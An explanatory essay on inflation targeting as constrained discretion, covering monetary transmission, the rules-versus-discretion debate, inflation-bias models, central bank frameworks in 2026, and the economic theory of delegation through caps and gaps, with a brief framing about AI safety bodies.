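# Inflation targeting as constrained discretion, and what AI safety bodies could take from it

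## Background: why governments hand interest rates to a central bank

Under inflation targeting, a government or central bank publishes a numerical goal for inflation, and the central bank sets interest rates to meet it. New Zealand, Britain, Canada and Sweden adopted the approach early, in the 1990s, and many other countries followed. The economists Ben Bernanke and Frederic Mishkin called it "constrained discretion" because the bank uses its own judgment in each decision but has publicly committed to keeping inflation low and stable.

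Handing interest rates to a central bank addresses an old problem of delegation. A government needs experts to make a technical decision but cannot be sure they will decide as it would wish. The same problem arises with AI safety bodies, meaning the public institutes, regulators, auditors and company teams that judge whether a developer may train, use or release an AI system. Whether the same arrangement would suit them depends on why it works for interest rates.

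### How an interest rate reaches prices

A central bank controls one very short-term interest rate. In Britain this is Bank Rate, the interest that commercial banks earn on money they leave overnight at the Bank of England. No bank will lend to another for less than it can earn there, so Bank Rate sets a minimum rate for overnight lending. Expectations of where Bank Rate will go next influence the rates on mortgages, savings and company loans.

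*About a rate of (general) interest*, by the Bank economists Burr and Willems (2024), traces the effects from there. When rates rise, households have more reason to save and firms put off investment. The pound tends to strengthen, which makes imports cheaper. Borrowers also cut their spending by more than savers increase theirs. Survey evidence suggests that British borrowers spend £50 less for every £100 added to their mortgage payments. With demand weaker, it is harder for firms to raise prices and for workers to win pay rises, so inflation falls.

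A central bank can temporarily influence output and employment only because prices and wages adjust slowly. If they all adjusted at once, a cut in interest rates would raise prices and leave output and employment unchanged. Before the pandemic, only about a fifth of British prices changed in any given month, and employers typically reset wages once a year. This slowness also delays the effect of interest rates on inflation. Burr and Willems report that, on data from 1997 to 2019, an unexpected rise of one percentage point in Bank Rate lowered the price level by 0.3% and GDP by 1.3% at the peak. Other British estimates put the fall in prices as high as 1%. Burr and Willems found that the effect on prices peaked after about one year and the effect on GDP after about two. The Bank of England's *The transmission mechanism of monetary policy* (1999) gave the opposite order, with the fullest effect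 on output after about one year and on inflation after about two. The delay is well established, though its exact timing is uncertain. Because of it, a committee that waits for inflation to appear will act too late, so it has to rely on a forecast that nobody outside can check when the decision is made.

Borrowing and saving depend mostly on the real interest rate, which is the stated rate minus expected inflation. An account paying 2% gives people little reason to save if they expect prices to rise by 5%. If people raise their inflation forecasts every time the central bank raises its rate, the rate increase has little effect. Central banks therefore want anchored expectations, meaning long-run inflation expectations that stay near the target when current inflation moves away from it.

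A spending boom is easy to deal with in principle, because it pushes up both inflation and output, and a higher interest rate brings both down. A supply shock is a change in costs, such as a rise in energy prices, that pushes inflation up and output down. It is harder to deal with because one interest rate cannot correct both. Raising the rate brings inflation back down sooner but deepens the fall in output, while holding it steady protects jobs but leaves inflation high for longer.

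Britain is going through such a shock. According to the Bank of England's *Monetary Policy Report* (2026) for November, conflict in the Middle East, then in its ninth month, had kept pushing up energy prices. Consumer price inflation was 3.5% in September, and the Bank expected it to reach about 5% by the middle of 2027, against a target of 2%. The Monetary Policy Committee voted 8–1 to raise Bank Rate to 4%, and the ninth member wanted 4.25%. Members had so far seen few signs of second-round effects, in which firms and workers respond to expensive energy by raising prices and wages throughout the economy. In July they had judged that a weak economy would help contain these effects, but they raised the rate in November because they thought the effects had become more likely.

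How firmly a central bank should respond to inflation also depends on what the public believes. *Introduction to "The Inflation-Targeting Debate"* (Bernanke and Woodford, 2004) summarises a model by Athanasios Orphanides and John Williams in which people forecast inflation from its recent path. If the bank lets inflation rise for a while after a cost shock, people may mistake the rise for a permanently higher rate. The bank then has to control inflation more tightly than would be best if everyone understood its intentions, so output absorbs more of the shock.

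### Rules against judgment

For decades economists argued over whether officials should make such judgments at all. Milton Friedman proposed in 1960 that the central bank should increase the money supply by a fixed percentage every year, whatever the state of the economy. Bernanke (2003) sets out the reasons in *"Constrained Discretion" and Monetary Policy*, a speech he gave as a governor of the US Federal Reserve. The Federal Reserve had let the money supply collapse in the 1930s, which Friedman's rule would not have allowed. A rule is also simple and predictable, and it leaves politicians with nothing to lobby for.

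No country has adopted anything so strict. Among the large historical systems, the closest was the gold standard, under which the central bank had to keep the currency at a legally fixed price in gold. Many economic historians credit it with stable prices and strong trade between 1870 and 1913. But governments often suspended it in wars and emergencies, and it broke down after the First World War.

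The main objection to rules is that the people who write them cannot foresee enough. New kinds of payment and new financial products changed the link between money and prices in ways that Friedman did not expect. He had wanted his rule in the US Constitution, and *Risks to Central-Bank Independence* (Rogoff, 2021) uses the episode as a warning against building an institution around one model of the economy. Another objection was logical: a central bank with discretion could do anything a good rule would require, and could do something else when the rule was wrong. Until 1977 this seemed to settle the matter in favour of discretion, as the economist Stanley Fischer observed a decade later.

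Meanwhile, discretion was going badly. US inflation rose from a little above 1% in 1964 to more than 14% in 1980, according to Bryan's *The Great Inflation*. In Britain and Japan it passed 20% during the 1970s. US unemployment rose too, from 5% in 1964 to above 7% ten years later. Policymakers had relied on the Phillips curve, a statistical relation between low unemployment and high inflation, and thought that slightly higher inflation would lower unemployment permanently. It lowered unemployment for a few years, because two decades of stable prices had led people to expect prices to stay stable. Then workers and firms came to expect inflation and built it into wages and prices, and the gain in jobs disappeared. Edmund Phelps and Friedman had warned of this in 1967 and 1968.

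The Federal Reserve tightened policy when inflation became bad enough and loosened it when the economy slowed, a pattern Bernanke calls "go-stop". Paul Volcker, who became chairman in 1979, ended this pattern by keeping policy tight through a deep recession in which unemployment peaked at 10.8%. The St. Louis Fed's *The Great Inflation* (2012) reports almost 25,000 business failures for 1982 and over 52,000 by 1984. The yield on ten-year government bonds peaked at 15.3% in September 1981, almost two years after Volcker announced the programme, so lenders evidently still expected high inflation. Much of the harm came from the Fed having to convince people again that it would control inflation.

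Discretion may not have been the only cause of the inflation of the 1970s. Oil prices quadrupled after the embargo of 1973 and tripled after the Iranian revolution of 1979, and no monetary regime would have prevented that. Bernanke thinks the role of oil is overstated. Oil prices tripled again between the end of 1998 and late 2000, yet core inflation, which excludes food and energy, stayed between 1.5% and 2%. The comparison is suggestive, though Bernanke concedes that the US economy had become more energy-efficient by then. Researchers also disagree about why officials erred. According to Weise (2008), in *Political constraints on monetary policy during the Great Inflation*, earlier research attributed the failed attempts at disinflation to misperceptions about the economy, such as overestimates of how much it could produce. The rival explanation is the one in Weise's title, political constraints.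 The two explanations call for different remedies, since better data would help with misperceptions but not with a president who wants low interest rates before an election.

### The inflation bias

Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, showed that a policy can be the best one to announce in advance but no longer the best one to carry out once people have relied on it. This problem, called time inconsistency, would remain even if officials understood the economy perfectly and faced no political pressure. In one of their examples, a government would prefer that nobody build on a flood plain, and says it will not pay for dams. But once houses stand there, protecting them is the sensible thing to do. People know this, so they build, and the government pays for the dams. Patents raise the same problem. Once an invention exists, the public would gain from cancelling the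 inventor's monopoly, but a government known to cancel patents would see fewer inventions.

Nobody in these stories is foolish or corrupt. Stokey (2003) stresses in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years* that the result holds even in a society of identical households, where households have no conflicting interests for the government to exploit.

For money, Barro and Gordon (1983), in *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy*, reduced the argument to a few lines. Let π be inflation and πᵉ the inflation that the public expected when it agreed wages and prices. In the simplest version the policymaker wants to minimise the loss

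L = π²/2 − b(π − πᵉ).

The first term is the cost of inflation, which grows faster as inflation rises. The second is the gain from surprise inflation. If prices rise by more than wage bargainers expected, firms hire more people and unemployment dips below its natural rate, the level it settles at when nobody is surprised. The government also gains because its debts lose real value. The number b measures the value of each percentage point of surprise inflation. It is positive because taxes and other distortions keep employment below the level that people would collectively prefer. An energy shock or a war may raise b.

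A policymaker who is free to choose inflation takes expected inflation, πᵉ, as given, because people have already signed their contracts. Raising inflation slightly adds to the loss at rate π and reduces it at rate b, so the policymaker raises inflation until π = b. With b = 3, inflation is 3%. But the public can work this out too, so it expects 3%. Inflation then brings no surprise, output doesn't rise, and the loss is 3²/2 = 4.5. If the policymaker could commit to zero inflation beforehand, the public would expect zero and the loss would be zero.

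| Situation (b = 3) | Expected inflation | Actual inflation | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public believes a promise of zero and the policymaker breaks it | 0 | 3 | −4.5 |
| Binding rule | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Free choice, which the public foresees | 3 | 3 | 4.5 |

The broken promise gives the best result in the table, and for that reason a bare promise of zero inflation is not believable.

Reputation can replace a binding rule, up to a point. Suppose, as Barro and Gordon do, that after a broken promise the public expects 3% inflation for one period and then trusts the policymaker again. A policymaker who breaks a promise of zero inflation gains 4.5 now and loses 4.5 next period. If the policymaker counts next period's loss at 90% of today's, the penalty is worth only 4.05, so zero inflation cannot last. A promise of slightly positive inflation can last, because the policymaker gains less by breaking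 it. The lowest rate that reputation will support is about 0.16% for this policymaker, and 1% for one who counts the next period at only half. These rates depend on the assumed length of the punishment, but in every version impatience makes low inflation harder to sustain.

The model explains less of the 1970s inflation than its fame suggests. Its policymaker inflates despite knowing that there is no lasting trade-off between inflation and unemployment, whereas the officials in Bernanke's account believed there was one. The inflation bias also depends on the policymaker wanting to push unemployment below the natural rate. Without that aim (b = 0), the bias disappears, which raises the question of who should hold the job.

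### Choosing the agent

Economists treat this as a relationship between a principal and an agent. The principal, here the government and behind it the public, delegates a decision to a better-informed agent, the central bank. Private information is what the agent knows and the principal cannot verify, such as the bank's reading of whether high energy prices are about to spread into wages. Bias is the gap between the decision the agent would like and the one the principal would want if it knew what the agent knows. In the example above, the public, deciding in advance, wants zero inflation and the policymaker chooses 3% when the time comes, so the bias is three percentage points. The principal could write the right decision into law if there were no private information, or leave the agent alone if there were no bias, but central banking involves both.

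Rogoff (1985), in *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target*, proposed that the government appoint a central banker who dislikes inflation more than the public does. A banker who minds it three times as much stops raising inflation where 3π = b, so inflation is 1% instead of 3%, and the public's loss falls from 4.5 to 0.5. Nobody has to trust a promise to keep inflation low, because the banker doesn't want to raise it further.

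The drawback of a conservative banker appears when there is a supply shock. In an invented example, the bank can split a shock of four points however it likes between higher inflation and lower output. The public minds both equally, and its loss is half the sum of their squares. The public would choose two points of each, for a loss of 4. The conservative banker chooses one point of inflation and three of lost output, for a loss of 5. A banker who cared only about inflation would take all four points out of output, for a loss of 8. Doubling the shock quadruples each loss, so the extra loss from having the conservative banker rises from 1 to 4. Rogoff concluded that the ideal banker places a large but finite weight on inflation.

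Referees disliked the idea. Rogoff later recalled their complaint that an "independent" central bank was only a veil that the government could remove whenever convenient. The complaint has some force, since an appointment binds nobody if the minister who made it can reverse it next week. Rogoff answered that legal and procedural friction could be enough. Very few countries had independent central banks in 1985, and their later spread suggests that governments do often respect that independence. Other economists kept the commitment for ordinary times and added an escape clause for shocks above a stated size. Bernanke and Mishkin's constrained discretion relies less on the banker's personal preferences and more on a public goal.

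## What Bernanke and Mishkin meant by constrained discretion

In *Inflation Targeting*, Bernanke and Mishkin (1997) described the regimes that several industrial countries had recently adopted as a broad framework that leaves the central bank "constrained discretion". Economists had long treated rules and discretion as the only two choices, but Bernanke and Mishkin argued that inflation targeting was neither, and in particular that it was not an ironclad rule of the kind Milton Friedman had wanted. The target sets where inflation should end up, while the central bank still decides what the interest rate should be this month and how much lost output to accept on the way.

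In his February 2003 speech, Bernanke reduced constrained discretion to two principles. The central bank must establish, through its words and especially its actions, a strong commitment to keeping inflation low and stable. It should also limit swings in output and employment over the business cycle, as far as that commitment and its imperfect knowledge allow.

Inflation comes first partly because it is what a central bank can control in the long run. The Federal Reserve's *Statement on Longer Run Goals* (2026) uses this reasoning to justify setting a numerical goal for inflation but not for employment. Monetary policy largely determines inflation over the longer run, whereas the highest sustainable level of employment depends mostly on the labour market, changes over time and cannot be measured directly.

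Bernanke's other reason is that the commitment makes it easier to fight recessions. In 2001 the Fed cut its interest rate by 4.75 percentage points in under a year, and expected inflation barely moved. When oil prices jumped in 1973, the public had already lost confidence that inflation would stay low, and core inflation rose from 2.6% to 9.8% in two years. In *A Perspective on Inflation Targeting* (2003), a speech he gave a month after the first, Bernanke judged the Fed's response too weak to contain inflation but strong enough to bring on a severe recession. The comparison makes the later Fed look somewhat better than it should, since the price of oil was falling for much of 2001.

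The order of the two principles rules out giving up on low inflation, or letting inflation drift, for the sake of jobs. It cannot mean that inflation comes first every month, because a bank would then have to cause a recession to remove a brief rise in petrol prices. British law has the same structure, since the Bank of England Act 1998 requires the Bank to maintain price stability and, subject to that, to support the government's policy for growth and employment.

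### A target is not a rule for interest rates

The best-known modern alternative to Friedman's rule comes from the economist John Taylor, who proposed a formula for the Fed's interest rate in 1993:

i = 2 + π + 0.5(π − 2) + 0.5x.

Here i is the interest rate, π is inflation and x is the percentage gap between output and its sustainable level. The first 2 is Taylor's estimate of the normal real interest rate, and the second 2 is the desired rate of inflation. If inflation is 4% and output is 1% too low, the formula gives an interest rate of 6.5%. Each extra point of inflation raises the interest rate by one and a half points, so the real rate rises too.

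Taylor's formula is an instrument rule because it prescribes how the bank sets its instrument, the interest rate, whereas an inflation target prescribes a result. Anyone with the data can check on the day of a decision whether the bank followed the formula. They must wait a year or two to check whether it hit an inflation target, and even then a miss may be due to bad luck.

The two camps are closer than this suggests. Bernanke points out that Taylor himself recommends using the formula as a guide, with policymakers free to depart from it. In practice, they disagree about whether the Fed should have to name a rule and justify departing from it. By 2017 the House of Representatives had passed a bill that would require the Fed to report on a rule of this type, and *Improving the Use of Discretion in Monetary Policy* (Mishkin, 2017) was partly a response to it.

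### What λ decides

Economists usually write the goals of an inflation-targeting bank as a loss to minimise:

L = (π − π*)² + λx².

Here π* is the inflation target and λ (lambda) is the weight on output relative to inflation. Because misses are squared, missing by two points is four times as bad as missing by one. The full version adds up the losses expected in all future periods, so λ also governs how quickly the bank tries to bring inflation back to target.

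λ matters mainly when a supply shock forces the bank to choose between inflation and output. Harrison and Waldron (2026), in *The MPC's remit and trade-off management*, work through the choice for the Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee. Suppose that a shock adds u points to inflation, and that each point of output gap moves inflation by κ points. Then

π − π* = κx + u.

The loss is smallest when inflation overshoots the target by λu/(κ² + λ) and output falls short by κu/(κ² + λ). With κ = 1 and a shock of four points, as in the earlier example of the conservative banker, the results are these:

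| λ | Inflation above target | Output below sustainable level |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (only inflation matters) | 0 | 4 |
| 0.25 | 0.8 | 3.2 |
| 1 (equal weights) | 2 | 2 |
| Infinite (only output matters) | 4 | 0 |

Rogoff's conservative banker, who accepted one point of inflation and three points of lost output, has a λ of one third. In 2017 Mark Carney, then Governor of the Bank of England, suggested that a λ of 0.25 roughly matched the committee's past behaviour.

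The best choice also depends on the economy. If κ were 0.5, lowering inflation by one point would reduce output by two points. A bank with λ = 0.25 would then tolerate two points of excess inflation instead of 0.8, though its preferences are the same. Without a response, the shock would raise expected inflation, which would lower the real interest rate and stimulate spending, so even the bank in the last row must raise its rate to keep output where it was.

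The economist Lars Svensson called inflation targeting "strict" when λ = 0 and "flexible" when λ is positive. Strict targeting is mostly a theoretical case. Bernanke judged that one or two central banks came close to it in the early days, but that none did by 2003. Mervyn King, who was about to become Governor of the Bank of England, used the term "inflation nutters" for officials who would practise it.

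Flexible targeting and constrained discretion overlap, but flexible targeting describes the bank's objectives, while constrained discretion describes how much its principal leaves it to decide. If a parliament wrote into law the weight the bank must give output relative to inflation (say, λ = 0.25), the bank would still be a flexible targeter but would have much less discretion.

Britain does not specify a value for λ. The government sets the committee's goal in a document called the remit, which gives a target of 2% and warns that rushing back to it could cause "undesirable volatility in output". This implies only that λ is above zero. Harrison and Waldron call the remit an incomplete contract between the government and the committee. In *Remaining Anchored*, a speech he gave as the Bank's Governor, Bailey (2026) defends the omission as deliberate, arguing that the right weight depends on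 the shock.

Bailey used the energy shock of 2026 as his example. Higher petrol and heating prices raise inflation directly, and higher interest rates would take effect only after most of that rise had passed, so λ should be high. λ should be moderate as firms pass on their energy costs, and low for second-round effects. The committee had held Bank Rate at 3.75% at its last meeting before the speech, and Bailey warned that it would become less tolerant of high inflation if signs of second-round effects appeared. The rise in November is consistent with what he said.

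If λ moves with the committee's reading of the economy, though, almost any decision is consistent with some value of λ. An outsider who sees the committee hold rates cannot tell whether its members care more about output than they did last year or are more optimistic about wages.

### The argument and its critics

The case for constrained discretion depends on three claims. Central banks need judgment because nobody can foresee the shocks they will face. They also need commitment because the public reacts to what it expects them to do. The third claim is that a public goal provides enough of that commitment.

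The need for judgment has the best evidence behind it. Mishkin recalls that the Swiss central bank had set targets since 1980 for the growth of the monetary base, which is cash plus banks' deposits at the central bank. In 1988 a new payment system and new liquidity rules sharply reduced the deposits that Swiss banks needed to hold there. The central bank kept to its target even though the money it supplied now supported far more spending, and inflation rose above 5%.

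Mishkin's main test is the financial crisis that began in August 2007. The American economy was still growing fast and inflation was rising, so Taylor's formula implied raising the interest rate by 0.38 percentage points between the second and fourth quarters of that year, but the Fed cut it. By the second quarter of 2008 the Fed's rate was about 2%, while the formula still gave about 4%. Mishkin, who declares a conflict of interest because he sat on the Fed's board at the time, says he argued for faster cuts because of what he had read about earlier financial crises, with little hard data. He concedes that a more sophisticated rule might have done better, but doubts that anyone would have written a suitable one before the crisis.

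Taylor criticizes the Fed's policy from a few years earlier. He argues that it kept interest rates too low before the crisis, and that this was a key reason for the housing bubble. Mishkin agrees that policy was too loose, since inflation went above 2%, but he thinks the mistake was minor and does not accept that it caused the bubble. The disagreement matters because, if Taylor is right, discretion helped to create the emergency in which Mishkin shows it working best.

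Policymakers who use judgment also have to rely on poor measurements. Brookings' *Rethinking Fed operations* (2026) reports that over three decades, estimates of the output gap made at the time missed by 1.2 percentage points on average and had the wrong sign in nearly one in five quarters. An error of 1.2 points shifts the interest rate given by Taylor's formula by 0.6 points. A committee using its judgment also needs to know the output gap, so these errors are a reason for caution under either system and do not favour rules.

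Mishkin argues that central banks need commitment because short-sighted politicians put pressure on them, and they are never wholly insulated from it. Barro and Gordon's model instead attributes the inflation bias to central bankers themselves, but Mishkin doesn't believe that they want to create surprise inflation. Bernanke makes the broader point that a cut in interest rates can have quite different effects depending on what people infer from it about later decisions. He compares this with rocketry, because economists in the 1960s hoped to steer the economy with the mathematics that engineers used for missiles. People, unlike missile parts, try to work out what the policymaker will do next.

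Few economists dispute that, but Donald Kohn, who served on the Fed's board with Bernanke, doubted that the United States needed a formal target to get the benefit. The Fed had no announced target in 2003, yet core inflation had been low and steady for six and a half years. Kohn thought the Fed's flexibility had contributed to this success, and that adopting a target would mean losing some of that flexibility for little gain.

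Bernanke replied that more flexibility is not always better. Ulysses, for example, had himself tied to the mast because he knew what he would do when he heard the Sirens. Bernanke allowed that a bank with a strong reputation can manage with looser guidelines, but a reputation has to be earned repeatedly, and an explicit framework may outlast the people who earned the reputation. This answers Kohn in principle, but leaves open how much the Fed stood to gain from such a framework in 2003, when its reputation was about as good as it had ever been.

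The weakest of the three claims is that a public goal is enough of a commitment. Benjamin Friedman, a Harvard economist, objected that a target for inflation alone hides the choice between inflation and jobs. The bank still makes that choice, but it talks only about inflation, so the public never gets to debate the weight on output. Bernanke partly answers this in his speech by saying that inflation targeting is consistent with any weights, so "growth hawks" can use it as well as "inflation hawks". That should reassure people who fear that a target means neglecting jobs, but it also supports Friedman's point, because the public cannot tell from a framework that fits every value of λ which one the bank is using.

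Those who favour instrument rules complain that inflation targeting leaves too much to discretion. Mishkin first replies that countries with inflation targets have kept inflation low and expectations steady, so the critics are "fighting the last war". He wrote that in 2017, and it has held up poorly since. His second reply is more useful. He admits that a target alone may constrain too little, because interest rates affect inflation so slowly that the public may wait several years to learn whether the central bank did its job. He proposes that the bank explain in advance how it would change interest rates if the economy changed, so that the public could judge each decision when the bank makes it.

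Norway's central bank does roughly this. It publishes the path it expects for its interest rate, with a range around it, and describes how the path would shift in several scenarios. Mishkin expects a second benefit. If investors know that the bank will cut rates when demand weakens, long-term interest rates fall as soon as bad news arrives, before the bank acts. If the bank instead promises to hold rates until a given date, good news on jobs raises expected inflation while the promised rate stays fixed, so the real interest rate falls when it should rise. Mishkin and several co-authors found that American bond yields responded less to economic news when the Fed tied its guidance to dates.

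Mishkin wants the bank to revise its plans as it learns and to explain each revision, so his remedy is not a return to Taylor's rule. But a bank that is always allowed to revise its plans can usually find a reason to do so.

### The Federal Reserve's loose constraint

The Fed's history shows how little constraint "constrained discretion" can involve. Congress gave the Fed the goals of maximum employment, stable prices and moderate long-term interest rates, but did not quantify or rank them. In July 1996 the members of its rate-setting committee agreed to work towards inflation of 2%, and the chairman, Alan Greenspan, warned them not to tell the public. Bernanke raised the idea of a public target again in 2009, as chairman. Barney Frank, who led the House committee that oversees the Fed, opposed it because setting a target for inflation but not for employment during a recession would suggest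 that the Fed did not care about jobs. The Fed announced its 2% goal in January 2012.

In 2020 the Fed changed its strategy to "flexible average inflation targeting". After a period of inflation below 2%, it would let inflation run above 2% for a while to make up the shortfall. Brookings argues that the pledge constrained nothing, because the Fed never supplied the critical details of how it would work. The Fed also made no matching promise to make up for inflation above 2%. Brookings thinks this probably delayed the response to the inflation of 2021.

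The Fed dropped the scheme in 2025 and reaffirmed the new text in January 2026. It now promises to act forcefully to keep long-term inflation expectations at 2%. When its goals for inflation and employment conflict, it "follows a balanced approach", which takes account of how far each is from where it should be and how long each may take to return. This describes flexible targeting without specifying λ. According to Bailey, the British remit differs by putting price stability first, which limits how high λ can go. He also sees it as giving the committee more freedom within that limit, because the Fed's word "balanced" already suggests how to treat a trade-off.

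Kevin Warsh, who became chairman in May 2026, has stated the Fed's inflation goal more firmly while disclosing less about how the Fed will reach it. Warsh (2026) calls 2% "a firm, fixed target" in *In Our Time*. He also rejects Mishkin's remedy, at least for now. He argues that economists do not understand the economy well enough for the Fed to commit to an explicit account of how it would respond to new data, and that what matters for good policy changes over time. Guidance can also mislead the Fed. If investors take their cue from the Fed while the Fed reads the economy from market prices, each gets back its own views instead of new information. He also suggests that guidance slowed the Fed's reaction in 2021.

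The events of 2021 count against binding promises, including those tied to data. In September 2020 the Fed had said that it would keep rates near zero until employment reached its maximum and inflation was on course to exceed 2% for some time. That promise had no date, but it still constrained the Fed. Brookings is asking for something weaker. It wants the Fed to say how it would expect to respond to a given event, without promising to do so, and to publish each committee member's economic forecast beside that member's interest rate forecast. At present a reader who sees that one member expects high rates cannot tell whether that member foresees strong growth, fears inflation or weighs the same outlook differently from colleagues. Publishing the two forecasts together would partly expose Benjamin Friedman's hidden trade-off without binding anyone.

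Warsh would rather the public judge the Fed by results. Adam Posen, president of the Peterson Institute for International Economics, objects in Semafor's *Warsh's hawkish turn meets its skeptics* that a Fed which decides at the last minute, with no consistent record, is avoiding accountability for its past mistakes. The results so far are poor. Inflation has exceeded the goal for close to six years, according to the *Transcript of Chairman Warsh's Press Conference Opening Statement* (2026) from October. Warsh describes expectations as still anchored, which is some evidence that the goal still influences them, though Brookings warns that the long overshoot is eroding the Fed's credibility.

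The strategy may change again. The Federal Reserve's *Inflation Frameworks* (2026) introduces a task force under the economists Gregory Mankiw, Thomas Sargent and William White to reconsider how the Fed understands and responds to inflation. KEYT, a California broadcaster, reported that Warsh's task forces should finish by the end of the year. For now, the Fed has a 2% inflation target that it chose itself and may revisit every January. Its strategy statement sets no limit on how far or for how long inflation may stray from that target.

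## Interval delegation: why limits can beat both a fixed rule and full freedom

Bernanke and Mishkin argue for giving a central bank both freedom and limits, but offer no way to work out how much of each it should have. The economic theory of delegation provides one, at least in simple cases.

Bengt Holmström posed the basic problem in 1977 and returned to it in *On the Theory of Delegation* (1984). A principal needs a decision from an agent who is better informed but biased. The principal cannot see the facts that determine which decision is right, and cannot tie the agent's pay to its decision. The principal can only choose which actions to permit, and the agent then takes the permitted action it likes best. A fixed rule permits one action, and full freedom permits all of them. Interval delegation permits every action between two fixed limits, and a cap is the case with only an upper limit.

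If the principal could charge the agent for choosing high actions, the agent would choose them only when the state justified the price. Amador and Bagwell (2011) point out in *The Theory of Optimal Delegation With an Application to Tariff Caps* that such payments are often impossible. Legal rules may stop a regulator from paying a firm based on the firm's choices, and governments rarely pay each other to settle trade disputes.

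### A worked example

Suppose the state θ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The principal wants the action to equal θ. The agent has an upward bias of μ, so it wants the action to equal θ + μ. Each side's loss is the squared distance between the action and the one it wanted. With full freedom, the agent chooses θ + μ and the principal loses μ² in every state. Under a fixed rule, the best action is 0.5, which gives the principal an average loss of 1/12, or about 0.083.

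Now let the principal set a cap at c. In states below c − μ the agent gets what it wants, and the principal loses μ². In higher states the agent takes c, and the principal loses (c − θ)². Averaged over all states, the loss is

L(c) = μ²(c − μ) + [μ³ + (1 − c)³]/3.

Raising the cap slightly changes this loss at the rate μ² − (1 − c)². The loss is smallest where that rate is zero, at c = 1 − μ, and it then equals

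μ² − (4/3)μ³.

These formulas hold for biases up to 0.5.

| Bias μ | Best cap | Share of states in which it binds | Loss with the cap | Loss with full freedom | Loss with the best fixed action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 20% | 0.009 | 0.010 | 0.083 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 40% | 0.029 | 0.040 | 0.083 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 60% | 0.054 | 0.090 | 0.083 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 80% | 0.075 | 0.160 | 0.083 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 100% | 0.083 | 0.250 | 0.083 |

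With a bias of 0.3, the cap of 0.7 makes no difference in states up to 0.4, because the agent doesn't want to go above 0.7 there. The principal still loses 0.09 in each of those states. A lower cap would bind in some of them, but it would also reduce the action in the highest states, where it is already too low. Under the cap of 0.7, the action is 0.3 too high when θ = 0.4 and 0.3 too low when θ = 1. The states in which the cap binds average 0.7, the same as the cap, so the action is right on average across them. Amador and Bagwell show that the best limit has this property well beyond this example. A floor would not help here, since the agent never wants to go too low.

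A more biased agent hits any given cap in lower states. This lowers the average of the states in which the cap binds, so the principal should lower the cap too. At a bias of 0.5, the cap binds in every state and amounts to the best fixed action. With a larger bias, the principal can do no better than that fixed action.

The best cap, 1 − μ, is at least as good as full freedom in every state. The agent's error is always μ under full freedom and at most μ in either direction under the cap.

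The principal could instead keep the decision and ask the agent for advice. *Designing Public Information for Strategic Advice* (Jain and Roy, 2026) gives the formulas for comparing this with delegation. An agent that wants a high action will exaggerate, and the principal will discount what it hears. With a bias of 0.1, the most the agent can credibly report is whether the state is above or below 0.3. The principal then loses 0.031 on average, more than three times its loss with a cap. Once the bias exceeds 0.25, the advice is worthless.

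The cap does better because the principal commits not to interfere below it. When an agent with a bias of 0.3 chooses 0.5, the principal can work out that the state is 0.2 and would like to cut the action to that level. If the agent expected this, it would no longer choose 0.5 in that state, and its choice would stop revealing what it knows.

Moving from a fixed action of 0.5 to a cap of 0.7 also helps the agent in this example, cutting its average loss from 0.173 to 0.072. But the agent doesn't always gain. Melumad and Shibano (1991), in *Communication in Settings with No Transfers*, showed that if the two sides disagree enough, making the decision depend on the agent's information helps the principal but harms the agent.

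The example also assumes that the principal knows the size of the bias. Jain and Roy let the bias vary and ask when a principal who can commit to limits should commission a public study of it. They find that the study is worthwhile only if the bias might be large, because the principal would use it mainly to decide when to take discretion away.

### When a gap is better

Holmström concentrated on intervals, which he thought were common in practice. For one example, he proved that no other set of permitted actions would do better. The main alternative is a set with a gap, which permits some low actions and some high ones but none in between.

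Removing a few actions from the middle of the permitted range moves the agent down to the lower edge of the gap in some states and up to the upper edge in others. In the worked example, the two are equally likely, so the agent still overshoots by μ on average and the gap only adds scatter. But if low states are much more likely than the states just above them, the agent mostly moves down, as the principal would like.

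*Random Cap* (Jia 2026) gives an extreme case. With actions measured as in the worked example, the state is either 0.4 or 0.9, with equal probability, and the agent wants 0.1 more than the principal. If the principal permits only the actions 0.4 and 0.9, the agent always takes the one the principal wants. In the low state it would prefer 0.5, but it takes 0.4 because that is much closer to 0.5 than 0.9 is. No cap can achieve this, since even the best one, 0.9, lets the agent take 0.5 in the low state, for an average loss of 0.005. Jia shows that leaving a gap between the permitted actions also beats any cap when every state between 0 and 1 is possible, provided that most of the probability lies close to 0.4 and 0.9.

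A gap can also help when the agent reacts too little. Suppose the state is again equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, but the agent's preferred action rises only from 0.4 to 0.6 over that range. With full freedom, the principal loses 0.053 on average. A cap or a floor would increase the loss, because the actions are already too close together. If the principal permits only 0.25 and 0.75, the agent has to choose either a low or a high action, and the loss falls to 0.021. Melumad and Shibano studied biases that change steadily with the state, like this one, and found that an interval is best as long as the bias does not change too fast.

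Alonso and Matouschek (2008), in *Optimal Delegation*, worked out a general condition, which Hitzig and Niswonger (2022), in *Optimal Defaults, Limited Enforcement and the Regulation of Contracts*, restate. It uses a quantity called the backward bias,

T(θ) = F(θ) × [agent's preferred action at θ − average action the principal wants in states up to θ],

where F(θ) is the probability that the state is θ or lower. With squared losses, an interval can be best only if T curves upwards wherever the agent has a free choice. For the timid agent T = 0.4θ − 0.3θ², which curves downwards, so a gap wins. For an agent with a constant bias, the condition limits how quickly the likelihood of states may fall as θ rises. With a bias of 0.3 it may fall by about 3.3% for each rise of 0.01 in θ, and with a bias of 0.1 by about 10%. An interval is therefore more likely to be best when the bias is small, and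 Alonso and Matouschek prove more generally that it is best when the two sides' preferences are close enough.

Amador and Bagwell (2013) extended the theory beyond squared losses and applied it to trade. Members of the World Trade Organization agree on maximum tariffs, and some then charge less than the maximum. In the model, the government privately knows how hard its import-competing industries are lobbying. It charges the maximum when the pressure is strong and less when it is weak. In the simplest version, a cap is best whenever stronger pressure is at least as likely as weaker pressure. Amador and Bagwell also consider limits that an agent may exceed by accepting a penalty. Ambrus and Egorov (2009) do too in *Delegation and Nonmonetary Incentives*, where the penalty is bureaucratic paperwork.

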